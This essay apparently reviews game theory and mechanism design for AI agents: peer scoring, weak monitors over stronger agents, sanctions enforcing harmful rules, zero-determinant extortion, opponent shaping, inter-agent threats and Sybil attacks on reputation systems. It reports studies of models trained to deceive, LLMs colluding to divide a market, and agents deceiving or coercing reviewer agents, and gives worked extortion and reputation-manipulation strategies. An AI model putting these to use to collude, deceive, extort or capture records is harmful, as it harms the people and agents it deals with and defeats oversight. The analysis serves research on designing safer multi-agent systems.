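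The designer could offer a bonus for reporting a bias of 0.3. To keep the more biased agent honest, the bonus must be at least 0.237 points. But any bonus above 0.163 makes the less biased agent claim a bias of 0.3, so no bonus keeps both honest.

Bergemann and colleagues state the general condition under which bonuses can't stop agents from lying about their values. It concerns a ring of types in which each type claims to be the next, and the total they would gain from this before any bonuses. Bonuses can't change the total, because for each bonus, one type in the ring gains it and another gives it up. If the total is positive, at least one type will want to lie, whatever the bonuses are.

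The designer would not have this problem if it could observe *θ* afterwards and reward the right action directly, whatever the agent's bias. Incentives can work without knowledge of an agent's values when the designer can check the agent's results. Otherwise, the designer needs information from another source, such as a second agent.

### Scoring agents on each other's reports

Suppose two agents inspect a change to some software. If the change is safe, which it is half the time, both see a green light. If it is faulty, one of them, picked at random, sees red. Both agents would always like to approve. The designer, who sees neither light, scores each agent's report by comparing it with the other's:

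| Agent's report | Other reports green | Other reports red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 7 | 1 |
| Red | 9 | −9 |

An agent that sees red knows that the other saw green, so if the other is honest, it gets 9 for telling the truth and 7 for lying. An agent that sees green thinks there is a two in three chance that the other did too, so it expects 5 for telling the truth and 3 for lying. The designer then adds a payment that cancels each agent's wish to approve, and prohibits approval unless both report green. These amounts are nine times those in Bergemann and colleagues' example.

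They prove that this method can implement any rule the agents are able to follow, whatever the agents want. The result depends on some strong assumptions:

- *Rewards are unlimited and cost nothing.* If two types differ by only one percentage point in how likely they think a green report is, and a lie could gain 1 point, the designer has to multiply the basic scores by 5,000. That may be easy in training, where a reward is only a number, but not if the reward is money or computing power.
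- *Different types expect different things of their peers.* If a biased agent and an unbiased one have the same beliefs about the others, the scores cannot separate them. Nothing guarantees that agents with different values will also have different beliefs.
- *There are finitely many types.* Tian shows that the method can fail if bias varies continuously. Halving a small lie halves the gain from it but cuts the penalty to about a quarter, so a small enough lie still pays.
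- *The agents do not collude.* Honest agents average 6 points each in the example. If both always report green, they get 7 each and every faulty change goes through.

Collusion is a realistic worry because language models in the Cournot experiment divided a market between them. Even without collusion, the example has a bad equilibrium in which one agent always reports green and the other always reports red. Neither can gain by reporting differently, and the designer rejects every safe change. Bergemann and colleagues leave designing rules that prevent such outcomes to later work.

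Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested a related method on language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They scored each answer by how much it helped a separate "expert" model predict the other participants' answers. They did not tell the expert which answers were correct. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by these scores. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Ranking answers by the direct judgement of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

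The method worked best where answers follow from reasoning. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across topics in mathematics, but −0.56 across topics in general knowledge. In a group of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceivers scored better than honest models once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models mostly still scored better. Qiu and colleagues therefore have evidence that the method can sometimes work despite a dishonest majority, but no guarantee that it will.

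### Making two biases cancel out

Competition can also correct biases that the designer can't observe. Suppose two agents know *θ* and each chooses an action. One has a bias of 0.3 and the other −0.3. The designer knows that the biases are opposite, but not how large they are or which agent has which. Each agent's loss includes an added penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between the two actions.

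This penalty changes the agents' choices from *θ* + 0.3 and *θ* − 0.3 to *θ* + 0.03 and *θ* − 0.03. At that point, an agent that moved closer to its own favourite action would lose as much in penalties as it gained. The designer can bring both actions as close to *θ* as they like by making the penalty heavier.

Bergemann and colleagues prove this for any pair of biases on a known curve, provided one bias falls as the other rises and both reach zero together. The gap between the actions then reveals both biases, so the rewards can correct for them. This requires the designer to know everything about the agents' preferences except one number.

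If that knowledge is wrong, the same penalty can do very little. It always leaves the agents' average error equal to their average bias. Two agents with biases of 0.3 and −0.1 end up near *θ* + 0.1. If both have a bias of 0.3, they agree, incur no penalty and overspend as before. Two copies of one model may well share a bias in this way.

### A weak monitor over a strong agent

A designer might also use a weaker AI as a monitor. Suppose the monitor can observe a stronger agent's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but can't observe *θ*. Like the auditor in the solver–auditor game, the monitor has its own interests. Here, its payoff is highest when the action is *θ* + 0.1. The table shows how the designer's average loss depends on the monitor's powers.

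| The monitor can | Strong agent has no bias | Strong agent has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject the agent | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the agent's actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the agent's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets rewards can correct a biased agent almost completely, but it also pulls an unbiased agent towards the monitor's own preference. If the chance that the agent is biased is below 9%, the designer should let the monitor only approve or reject. Above 12%, the designer should let the monitor set rewards. Between 9% and 12%, limits on actions work best.

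Bergemann and colleagues also show how to remove the monitor's influence. The monitor may only choose from a menu of reward schedules, each of which exactly cancels one possible bias. Each schedule also offers rewards for two extreme actions, which tempt the strong agent only if the monitor has misstated its bias.

Suppose the agent's bias is 0.3 and the extreme actions are 1.8 and −0.8. The monitor would like to report a bias of 0.2, because the agent would then choose *θ* + 0.1. But whenever *θ* was above 0.9, the agent would choose 1.8 instead. The monitor loses 0.056 on average by lying and 0.010 by telling the truth, so it tells the truth. The agent then chooses *θ*, and the designer loses nothing. The designer only needs to know a limit on how large the monitor's bias can be, not the bias itself.

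This requires a monitor that measures the agent's bias perfectly. If the monitor mistakenly underestimates the bias by 0.05, the agent takes the extreme action 5% of the time and the designer loses 0.036 on average. The traps that deter lies also increase the designer's loss from honest mistakes like this one. If the monitor were free to set any rewards it liked, the same mistake would reduce the designer's payoff by only 0.023.

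### Better values or better knowledge

A developer can try to reduce a model's bias or try to be more certain what the bias is. Bergemann and colleagues compare the two for agents that can take any action and report any bias. Under fairly mild conditions, the designer can't do better than a single cap:

best cap = 1 − √(average bias² + variance of the bias)

The variance measures the designer's uncertainty. An agent with a known bias of 0.3 gets a cap of 0.7, and so does an agent whose bias is equally likely to be 0.06 or 0.42. Less bias and less uncertainty both justify a looser cap, so in this sense they are *substitutes*.

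They are *complements* in their effect on the designer's loss, so improving one makes improving the other more valuable. The next table gives average losses under the best cap, in thousandths. In the third column, the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below the average.

| Average bias | Loss if every agent has the average bias | Loss if the bias is uncertain | Gain from making every agent average | Gain from learning each agent's bias |
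|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.67 | 15.45 | 6.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 29.33 | 33.21 | 3.88 | 1.88 |
| 0.30 | 54.00 | 54.92 | 0.92 | 2.92 |
| 0.35 | 65.33 | 64.76 | −0.57 | 3.43 |

The fourth column shows the complementarity. An agent with a small average bias gets a loose cap, so an unexpectedly large bias can do more damage than it would under the tight cap given to a more biased agent. At an average bias of 0.35, variation in bias helps slightly, because the cap restrains the most biased agents while the designer still benefits from the less biased ones.

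The fourth column describes predictable training, which produces the same bias every time, though Bergemann and colleagues call this low variance "interpretability". By contrast, researchers who inspect a finished model learn whether that particular model has a bias of 0.2 or 0.4, and the designer can then set its cap to match. The last column shows that this knowledge is worth more when the average bias is larger. A developer whose training gives models nearly the right values therefore gains most by making the training more reliable. One whose training works badly has more reason to inspect each model and limit it accordingly.

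Incentives also affect which values a developer should try to instil, and a developer who relies on them when choosing how to train a model is worse off if they fail. Bergemann and colleagues consider training methods that lower an agent's average bias but make the bias more uncertain. Without a cap, the designer in their example chooses an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11. With the best cap, the designer accepts a standard deviation of 0.20 to bring the average down to 0.28. But if the agent finds a way around the cap, the designer loses about 0.116, compared with 0.106 under the training chosen without a cap.

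## Sanctions can sustain cooperation or almost anything else

A designer who sets rewards for agents usually has a good outcome in mind, but when agents enforce rules on one another, nothing guarantees that the rules are worth enforcing. In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves, made this point with a mathematical model in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

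In the model, agents meet in groups for many rounds. In each round they decide whether to cooperate, which costs them something, and then whether to punish anyone. Punishing also has a cost, though usually a smaller one than the target bears. Strategies that earn more become more common. The model has four main strategies:

- *Cooperator-punishers* always cooperate and punish defectors.
- *Reluctant cooperators* defect until somebody punishes them, and cooperate from then on. They never punish.
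- *Easy-going cooperators* always cooperate and never punish.
- *Moralists* always cooperate. They punish defectors, and they also punish agents that fail to punish.

### Why an agent obeys

Suppose that obeying a rule costs an agent *c* points, after subtracting anything the agent gets back from its own obedience. If *m* other agents are willing to punish, each notices a violation with probability *q*, and each takes *p* points from the violator, then obeying pays when

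*m* × *q* × *p* > *c*

This condition does not include the benefit to the rest of the group. Other agents' obedience may help or hurt the agent a great deal, but the effect is the same whether or not the agent itself obeys, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

For example, suppose ten agents share a computer. A useful rule requires each agent to delete its temporary files after a job. The agent loses 2 points by doing this and saves each of the others 1 point. A harmful rule requires each agent to send everybody a long report after a job. The agent again loses 2 points, and each of the others loses 1 point by reading the report. Every agent notices every violation, and each punisher takes 0.5 points from the violator.

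| | Delete files | Send reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of obeying | 2 | 2 |
| Loss from disobeying if the other nine punish | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Net gain from obeying | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Each agent's payoff if all obey | +7 | −11 |
| Each agent's payoff if nobody obeys | 0 | 0 |

An agent has the same reason to obey either rule, and five punishers are enough to provide it. Nobody gains from the reports, not even the agents that enforce them, so this problem differs from one party using sanctions for its own gain.

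### Who pays for the punishing

Now suppose that each punisher loses 0.2 points when it punishes a violator. An easy-going agent obeys the rule but leaves the punishing to others, so it earns slightly more than a punisher whenever somebody breaks the rule. Easy-going agents therefore replace punishers until so few punishers are left that breaking the rule earns more points than obeying it.

Boyd and Richerson found two ways in which punishment can survive this. In the first, the punisher gains enough from other agents' better behaviour. A lone punisher among nine reluctant cooperators spends 1.8 points once, and the other nine then save it 9 points in every later round by deleting their files. But an agent gains even more if another agent in its group does the punishing. As a result, punishment may spread at first but never becomes more than moderately common (Henrich and Boyd, 2001, *Why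 People Punish Defectors*). This first way also works only for useful rules, because a punisher that taught nine agents to send reports would lose 9 points a round.

The other way is to punish the agents that don't punish. An easy-going agent that lets one violation pass saves 0.2 points but loses 0.5 to each of the eight moralists, or 4 in total. Punishing therefore leaves an agent better off, whatever the rule requires. It also takes few points once moralists are common, because hardly anyone breaks the rule.

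Sanctions have more trouble establishing a rule than sustaining one. A single moralist can take only 0.5 points from a violator, and an agent that weighs this against the points it would lose by obeying will accept the fine. The moralist loses points without changing the violator's behavior, so a population that ignores the rule can go on ignoring it. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, suggest a solution based on coordination. People often punish free-riders as a group when the benefits outweigh the losses, whereas punishers in most earlier models acted without coordinating. In the example, agents could wait until five of them were ready to punish.

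Henrich and Boyd doubt that moralists are realistic. Few people would punish somebody for failing to punish somebody who failed to punish, and so on without end, and they write that this "seems like a mathematical trick". In their own model, people mostly copy whoever is doing best, but also conform by giving some weight to copying the majority. Conformity could sustain cooperation without any punishment only if it had more than half the weight, and then no new practice could ever spread. Sustaining punishment takes much less conformity, because when nearly everyone obeys, punishers have only occasional mistakes to punish, which lowers their payoffs very little. If agents in the example broke the rule by mistake 5% of the time, a weight of about 2% on copying the majority would be enough.

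In Henrich and Boyd's equation for the gain from cooperating, the benefit to the group also cancels out. Conformity would therefore sustain punishment for missing reports as reliably as punishment for leftover files.

A harmful rule may survive even if nobody gives up anything to punish those who break it. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* (Salahshour, 2022) models agents that play a prisoner's dilemma and then a second game. In one version of the second game, an agent gets 5 points if it holds out and the other yields, and 1 point if it yields and the other holds out. Both do badly if neither yields. Agents can avoid a clash by yielding to those that cooperated earlier and holding out against those that defected. A record of cooperation can then be worth up to 4 points, and nobody has to give up points to punish anyone. Whether cooperation survives depends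 on how much the cooperator gives up, not on how much others gain, so Salahshour concludes that norms with no benefit can evolve in the same way.

### Moralists at dinner

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, gave Boyd and Richerson's four strategies to language-model agents. Eight agents, all based on Llama 3 70B, played diners in two groups of four that shared the bill. Each chose a budget or a premium meal. The premium meal was more attractive, but the others paid part of its extra cost, so ordering the budget meal counted as cooperation.

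After each meal, the agents decided whether to scold those that had ordered the premium meal. Moralists could then scold agents that had not done so. Finally, agents tended to copy others that were doing better, under the same rule as in the small populations described earlier. The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals each, with two starting mixes and three ways of setting the costs. The table shows which strategies prevailed.

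| Starting mix | The model sets the costs | Penalty 3, punisher pays 1 | Penalty 6, punisher pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 2 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Reluctant | Moralists and cooperator-punishers | Moralists |
| 2 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 3 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Reluctant | Moralists | Moralists and cooperator-punishers |

When Warnakulasuriya and colleagues let the language model decide how much each side lost from a punishment, reluctant cooperators took over. In the first mix, this happened by the second meal. The researchers suspect that the model set the penalties too low. Fixed penalties of three or six times the punisher's own loss displaced the reluctant cooperators. An operator who tells agents to enforce a rule should therefore probably set the penalty too.

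Whether moralists or cooperator-punishers won was largely luck, because the two earn the same once everybody orders the budget meal. A group could therefore lose its willingness to punish non-punishers, and nobody would notice until somebody broke the rule.

These results are preliminary, as the researchers say, because there was only one run for each setting. The language model also had a limited role, since the prompts specified which strategy each agent followed and a formula determined when agents switched. The agents always ordered the meal their strategy called for, and very reliably punished others when their strategy required it. This is evidence that language models can carry out Boyd and Richerson's strategies, but not that they would adopt them without instructions.

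The simulations tested only a useful rule. The evidence on harmful ones comes from people.

### Paying to make the group poorer

In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) had 232 students in Melbourne play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone got 30 units of money and could put up to 20 into a common account. The researchers set the return lower than is usual in this game so that contributions did not make the group richer.

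In one version, each unit a member contributed paid 0.25 to each of the four members. The contributor lost 0.75 and the other three gained 0.75 between them, so the group's total did not change. In the harmful version, each unit paid 0.20 to each member, so the contributor lost 0.80, the other three gained 0.60 between them, and the group lost 0.20. Both a selfish individual and a group trying to maximize its earnings would therefore contribute nothing.

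In half the groups, members could also punish each other. After seeing what everyone had contributed, a member could pay 1 unit to take 3 units from another member. The table shows average contributions per person per round.

| Return to each member per unit | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Contributions started fairly high in all four conditions. Punishment kept them up, but without it they soon fell. Of those who could punish, 72% did so at least once.

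People who contributed less than the rest of their group received 1.20 penalty points per round on average, and those who contributed more received 0.35. Each point took away 3 units, so low contributors lost about 2.5 units more per round than high contributors. That difference is enough to cover the cost of contributing about three extra units, at 0.75 or 0.80 units each.

Abbink and colleagues report that members of punishing groups in the harmful game earned an average of 10.8 units less over the 20 rounds, "net of any expenditure on punishment". That is under 2% of the 600 units each person received. But the figure seems to leave out the penalties, because it exactly equals the loss from the extra contributions alone (2.7 more units per round × 0.2 × 20 rounds). The penalties probably did more damage. Each penalty point destroys 4 units, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Groups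 in the harmful game handed out an average of 39 points in the first 19 rounds, or about 39 units lost per member. A few very punitive groups pulled up that average, and the median was only 12.

Anyone who measured only contributions would have judged the punishment successful in both games. People can easily make the same mistake with AI agents, because a log can record how often agents obey a rule but not whether the rule does any good.

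### What people thought was right

The researchers made it difficult to punish out of revenge by hiding who had punished whom and shuffling the players' labels every round. In a survey afterwards, people mostly said they had punished for fairness or to raise contributions. Either answer could be an excuse, and even a selfish player might want others to contribute more.

Abbink and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 115 people read the instructions for the harmful game, with or without punishment, and rated how socially appropriate each possible contribution was. Participants could earn an extra $10 by choosing the most common answer. This gave them a reason to report what they thought others believed, which is closer to a social norm than a private opinion is.

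More than half rated contributing nothing as "very inappropriate", though it was the best choice for the group. On average, people judged contributions below 5 units inappropriate and those above 5 appropriate. They judged this way whether or not the game included punishment, so punishment did not create the norm. Abbink and colleagues suggest that people were applying a familiar rule about generosity or fairness without checking its effect in this game. They compare this to exchanging Christmas gifts, which is generous but inefficient.

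It is less certain that the norm would last. Some participants saw a record of 19 real rounds before rating contributions for the final one. They were more tolerant of contributing nothing than people who rated the opening round, although the difference was statistically clear only in the game without punishment. They may have noticed that contributing was wasteful, or just seen that others had stopped. In the game with punishment, those who saw more of it condemned zero contributions more strongly. The correlation was substantial (0.67) but comes from only 30 people. Abbink and colleagues think punishment may have slowed the norm's decline, but they leave open whether the norm is stable in the long term. They also can't rule out that some contributors acted on personal moral conviction and would have contributed whatever others thought.

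### Which rules people will enforce

In Boyd and Richerson's model, moralists can enforce any rule, but real people are choosier about what they punish. In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people play prisoner's dilemmas, each time with a different computer-controlled partner. The partners cooperated either 60% or 40% of the time, and the researchers told participants in advance whether most would cooperate or defect. After each game, participants could pay up to 3 points to take ten times that amount from their partner.

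Defectors in a mostly defecting group punished cooperators far less often than cooperators in a mostly cooperative group punished defectors, so people weren't simply punishing whatever was unusual. Punishing somebody for cooperating is called *antisocial punishment*, and it was more common when most partners cooperated. Philippsen and colleagues suggest that some people resent pressure to be good. The majority still had some influence, since cooperators punished defectors more when defection was rarer.

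Antisocial punishment can undermine a useful rule even when it is uncommon. Suppose that five agents in the example punish those that leave files behind, but two others punish those that delete them. An agent now loses 2.5 points in penalties for leaving files and 1 point for deleting them. Deleting files therefore saves 1.5 points in penalties but takes 2 points of effort, so the rule fails even though most of the punishers support it. Researchers comparing countries have found more antisocial punishment where cooperation is low, but as Philippsen and colleagues note, either could cause the other.

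Their result limits what Abbink and colleagues found but doesn't contradict it. Somebody who contributes nothing in the harmful game looks like a free-rider in an ordinary one, so people who dislike free-riding will punish them. They might not punish somebody for breaking a pointless rule unrelated to sharing. A 60% majority is also a weak norm. Outside the laboratory, people enforce rules that look nothing like cooperation. Abbink and colleagues give the example of "honour killings" of rape victims.

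There is less reason to expect this selectiveness from AI agents. The dining agents punished ordering a premium meal because their prompts told them to, and an operator could just as easily tell them to punish ordering a budget one. A model might object to an obviously cruel rule, but it would be unlikely to object to a rule about sending reports.

### When agents can leave

The group's benefit matters again if agents can leave. Suppose an agent in the example can move to another computer, where nobody enforces either rule and it gets 0 points. It will stay with a group that deletes files, where it gets 7, and leave one that sends reports, where it gets −11. Punishment within the group doesn't change this unless members can also punish an agent for leaving.

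Fowler's *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation* (2005) uses an evolutionary model in which agents can stay out of the group's project and take a small fixed payoff. Moralists can enter this population and always come to dominate it. But this requires a project worth joining, because agents would have no reason to take part if doing so left them worse off than staying out.

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had people choose in every round between a group whose members could punish each other and a group whose members could not. Participants could see how people in both groups were doing. Most began in the group without punishment, but by the end nearly everyone had moved to the group with punishment, where they contributed almost everything they could.

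Contributions made everybody richer in that experiment, so people abandoned the group without sanctions. It is reasonable to guess that the wish to earn more would also make people leave the punishing groups in Abbink and colleagues' harmful game, where members earned less than people who could not punish, but neither experiment tested this. People would also need to see both groups' results, and those who have only lived under a bad rule may have nothing to compare it with.

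An agent can lose more by leaving than by staying. If it lost 12 points by moving to another computer, it would keep sending reports. Many AI agents can't move at all, because an operator decides where they work. The operator can withdraw them, and it has good reason to if a rule wastes its money.

But agents and operators have no reason to leave a group whose rule harms only outsiders. If a group of sellers punishes any member that cuts its prices, every seller may earn more by staying, while customers pay higher prices.

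## Incentives as a means of domination, and limits on those who set them

Pettit defines domination as the power to interfere in somebody's choices at will, without an effective check. His best-known example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still depends on the master's goodwill and has to be careful not to lose it. By this definition, customers who pay a cartel's prices are worse off, but the cartel dominates them only if they have to buy from it and nobody can stop it from charging what it likes.

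An AI agent might have this power over other agents, AI systems might have it over people, and whoever sets the rewards and penalties might have it over everyone subject to them. The last of these is the hardest to do without, because a penalty works only if somebody can impose it.

Becker's case for rare checks and heavy fines leaves out how an enforcer can abuse a heavy fine. An enforcer that can take 400 points from anyone it accuses can also threaten to accuse an innocent agent and demand favours worth almost 400 points. If the largest fine is 4 points, it can't demand favours worth more than 4. A designer who worries about domination therefore has a reason to prefer frequent checks and small fines.

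### How one player can control another's payoff

A player with no official power can sometimes set another player's incentives too. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a way to do this in a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat indefinitely. Each gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. One player, X, can choose a strategy that guarantees

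X's average − 1 = 3 × (Y's average − 1)

whatever the other player, Y, does. Since each of them can get 1 point by defecting, X takes three times as much of the gain from cooperation as Y does. Press and Dyson call this extortion, and the 3 is the *extortion factor*.

X only has to remember the last round. The table gives one strategy that works.

| Last round | Chance that X cooperates next | Change from X's last move | X's gain over 1, minus 3 × Y's gain over 1 |
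|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | −4 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −13 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows how much X's chance of cooperating differs from what X has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. These differences have to average zero over a long game, because X's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall for ever. Every number in the last column is 26 times the number beside it, so the last column also averages zero, which gives the equation above. Y decides how often each row occurs, but the equation holds whatever Y does, even if Y has a longer memory. Press and Dyson prove this with determinants, so game theorists call these *zero-determinant* strategies.

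If Y always defects, X soon stops cooperating and both get 1. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, which gives X an average of 3.73 and Y 1.91. Full cooperation is Y's best reply. A high rate of cooperation therefore does not rule out exploitation. The record of moves alone would show Y cooperating all the time and X most of the time. Milinski, in *Extortion*, even calls the strategy "prosocial" because it gets the victim to cooperate.

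X can also fix Y's average score at any level from 1 to 3, whatever Y does, although X can't fix its own. Press and Dyson point out that X could make Y's score depend on some arbitrary feature of Y's last 1,000 moves. X might hold Y at 2.5 points a round while Y does what X wants, and at 1.5 otherwise. This comes close to domination as Pettit describes it, and X needs no office or court to do it.

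The same algebra shows that X can enforce equal scores by playing tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If only X cooperates in a round, X scores 5 points less than Y and its next move changes by −1. If only Y cooperates, X scores 5 points more and its next move changes by +1. By the argument above, the difference between their scores averages zero. Y can raise its own score only by raising X's, so it does best by cooperating, and both get 3.

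*Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends this to games whose payoffs change from round to round, and shows how an agent can discover an equalising strategy from experience, without any agreement with its opponent. In the paper's example, a selfish learner quickly learns to cooperate against tit-for-tat, but does best against most other fixed strategies by always defecting.

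A player who enforces equal shares is like the kind master, because it could switch to extortion at any time. But Press and Dyson note that if Y also knows the mathematics, each player can set the other's score, and they could agree to set both at 3. Each player's power then limits the other's. Extortion depends on one player knowing more than the other or being better able to commit to a strategy.

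### When extortion fails

Y can refuse X's demand by always defecting, which loses Y 0.91 points a round and X 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to an *ultimatum game*, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. X may lower its demand if it is watching, but if X is a program that nobody will update, Y loses points and gains nothing by refusing.

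Y can also commit first. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) looks for *unbending* strategies, against which an extorter earns less the more it demands. Some of these are also zero-determinant strategies. Suppose Y always cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round, 30% of the time if only Y did, 80% if only X did, and 20% if both defected. This guarantees that Y's score falls short of 3 points by twice as much as X's. Together with the equation X enforces, this fixes both scores.

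| Extortion factor | Y gives in: X, Y | Y is unbending: X, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.11, 1.22 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 |

If Y refuses to give in, X does best by asking for an equal split. But as long as X keeps demanding more, Y does worse by refusing than by giving in, so the winner is whichever player the other believes will not adjust. This is a problem for people who deal with software, which can be very good at not adjusting.

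Extorters do worse under selection. When two of them meet, neither cooperates after a round of mutual defection, so they keep defecting and get 1 point each. With an extortion factor of 3, they can spread among agents that always cooperate, but only until they make up 44% of the population. Against the unbending strategy above, they die out from any starting mix in a large population, because unbending agents score higher against both types: 3 versus 2.20 against unbending agents, and 1.40 versus 1 against extorters.

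Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, make the same point about players who fix their opponent's score. A strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points gets 2.45 against *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. The strategy outscores *win-stay, lose-shift* but still goes extinct, because its copies get only 2 points when they play each other, while *win-stay, lose-shift* players get 3 from each other.

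Strategies that ensure the player never outscores its opponent are much more successful. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call these strategies *generous*. The unbending strategy in the table is one of them. They simulated populations that could try any strategy that remembers only the previous round. The populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict. Very small populations are an exception, because in them outscoring a rival is an advantage even when it lowers the player's own score.

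This result might not hold for AI agents in two cases. First, extorters that recognise each other can cooperate among themselves and extort everyone else. They would get 3 from each other and 3.73 from agents that always cooperate, so they could take over a population of such agents. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be brief, because other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition, but a company could give its agents a digital signature that outsiders can't forge. Second, selection can remove an extorter only if something can replace it, and a platform with no competitors can't be replaced and never has to play against copies of itself.

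### Programs that extort people

Laboratory experiments have paired people with computer programs that play these strategies. Chen and Fu report that in the earlier experiments, the programs outscored their human opponents but greatly reduced their own scores, because people cooperated much less. People seemed willing to lose money to deny an unfair opponent its gains.

That resistance can weaken, as it did in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where the game went on longer and the players knew that they faced a computer. They eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs earned a higher average payoff than they would have from mutual cooperation. One plausible reason is that a machine doesn't learn from being punished. People who deal with an AI system every day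 are in much the same position, so human pride may not keep AI systems in check.

Whoever sets the rules can also make extortion harder to discipline. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Chen and Fu study games in which a player can earn a bonus for beating the other. They report that opponents of extorters may give up trying to discipline them in these conditions, though the opponents' occasional defections still lower the extorters' payoffs. An operator who ranks its agents against each other and rewards the winners creates such a bonus.

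### Shaping what another agent learns

Press and Dyson derived their strategies mathematically, but a language model can find something similar through training. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, on 20-round games. An ordinary learner adjusted itself after each game to raise its own score, and treated its opponent as fixed. When two ordinary learners played the prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting and scored 1 point each.

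The researchers then replaced one of the pair with a *shaper*. It played five games in a row against the learner, saw a running count of past outcomes, and adjusted itself only after the fifth game. Its training therefore rewarded it for its effect on what the learner learned in between. The shaper led the learner into habits it could exploit in three competitive games:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- *matching pennies*, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ
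- *chicken*, in which each player wants the other to swerve but both crash if neither does

The same method improved the result for both players in two cooperative games, a *stag hunt* and a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can settle for a hare alone.

Extortion changes what the victim gains by cooperating. Shaping instead changes the victim's habits, and the new habits may last after the shaper has gone. But this kind of shaping only works on an opponent that retrains itself after every game. A company can protect a deployed model by not training it on records of its dealings with strangers, or by checking those records before training.

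### Threats between agents

Open threats are a cruder way to change someone's incentives, and so far they seem to work less well on language models. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one agent could influence another through persuasion, deception or coercion. In most tests, one agent sought approval for a proposal that a reviewing agent had good reason to reject. In the coercion tests, the first agent also had tools it could use to impose penalties.

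All three methods led reviewers to approve more proposals. Deception had the largest effect, and coercion had the smallest and least consistent. Reviewers that rejected a proposal after a threat usually mentioned the threat and said it had not affected their decision, while those that approved a proposal after a threat never gave the threat as a reason. Agents that made threats almost always argued their case as well, so it is hard to know how much the threats contributed. Some models mostly refused to coerce anyone.

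A threat is a conditional penalty, so it works only on an agent that cares about the penalty. A reviewer with nothing of its own at stake can easily act on principle, but an agent that trades on its own account or depends on another agent's services might be easier to intimidate. Smith and colleagues add that their tests gave the threatening agent more leverage than a well-designed system would.

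### Capturing the records

An agent that can't frighten others may still gain power over them by controlling the information they rely on. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how this could happen where agents from many organisations meet and nobody is in charge. For example, an agent could manipulate a reputation system by registering many identities that vouch for each other, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*.

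Suppose buyers deal only with sellers that have at least 90% good reports. A dishonest seller with five good reports and five bad ones needs 40 invented good ones to qualify, but an honest seller with 20 good reports and no bad ones falls below 90% after only three invented complaints. Ruining a record takes far fewer identities than repairing one, so an agent that controls a few dozen identities could threaten honest sellers as well as advertise itself, and those sellers would have nobody to complain to.

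Tool registries, the public directories where agents find software such as product-comparison services, are another target. Whoever controls a popular tool can skew the comparisons or collect the data that agents send to it. Agents already write much of this software. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents. The share of these servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

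Advantages of this sort can compound. An agent with a good reputation attracts more business, which brings it more good reports, and an agent that negotiates better can buy more computing power and become better still. Reid and colleagues present such capture as a possibility that nobody has yet observed at scale. The nearest evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. This shows how easily one person can run many identities, but not that anyone has taken control.

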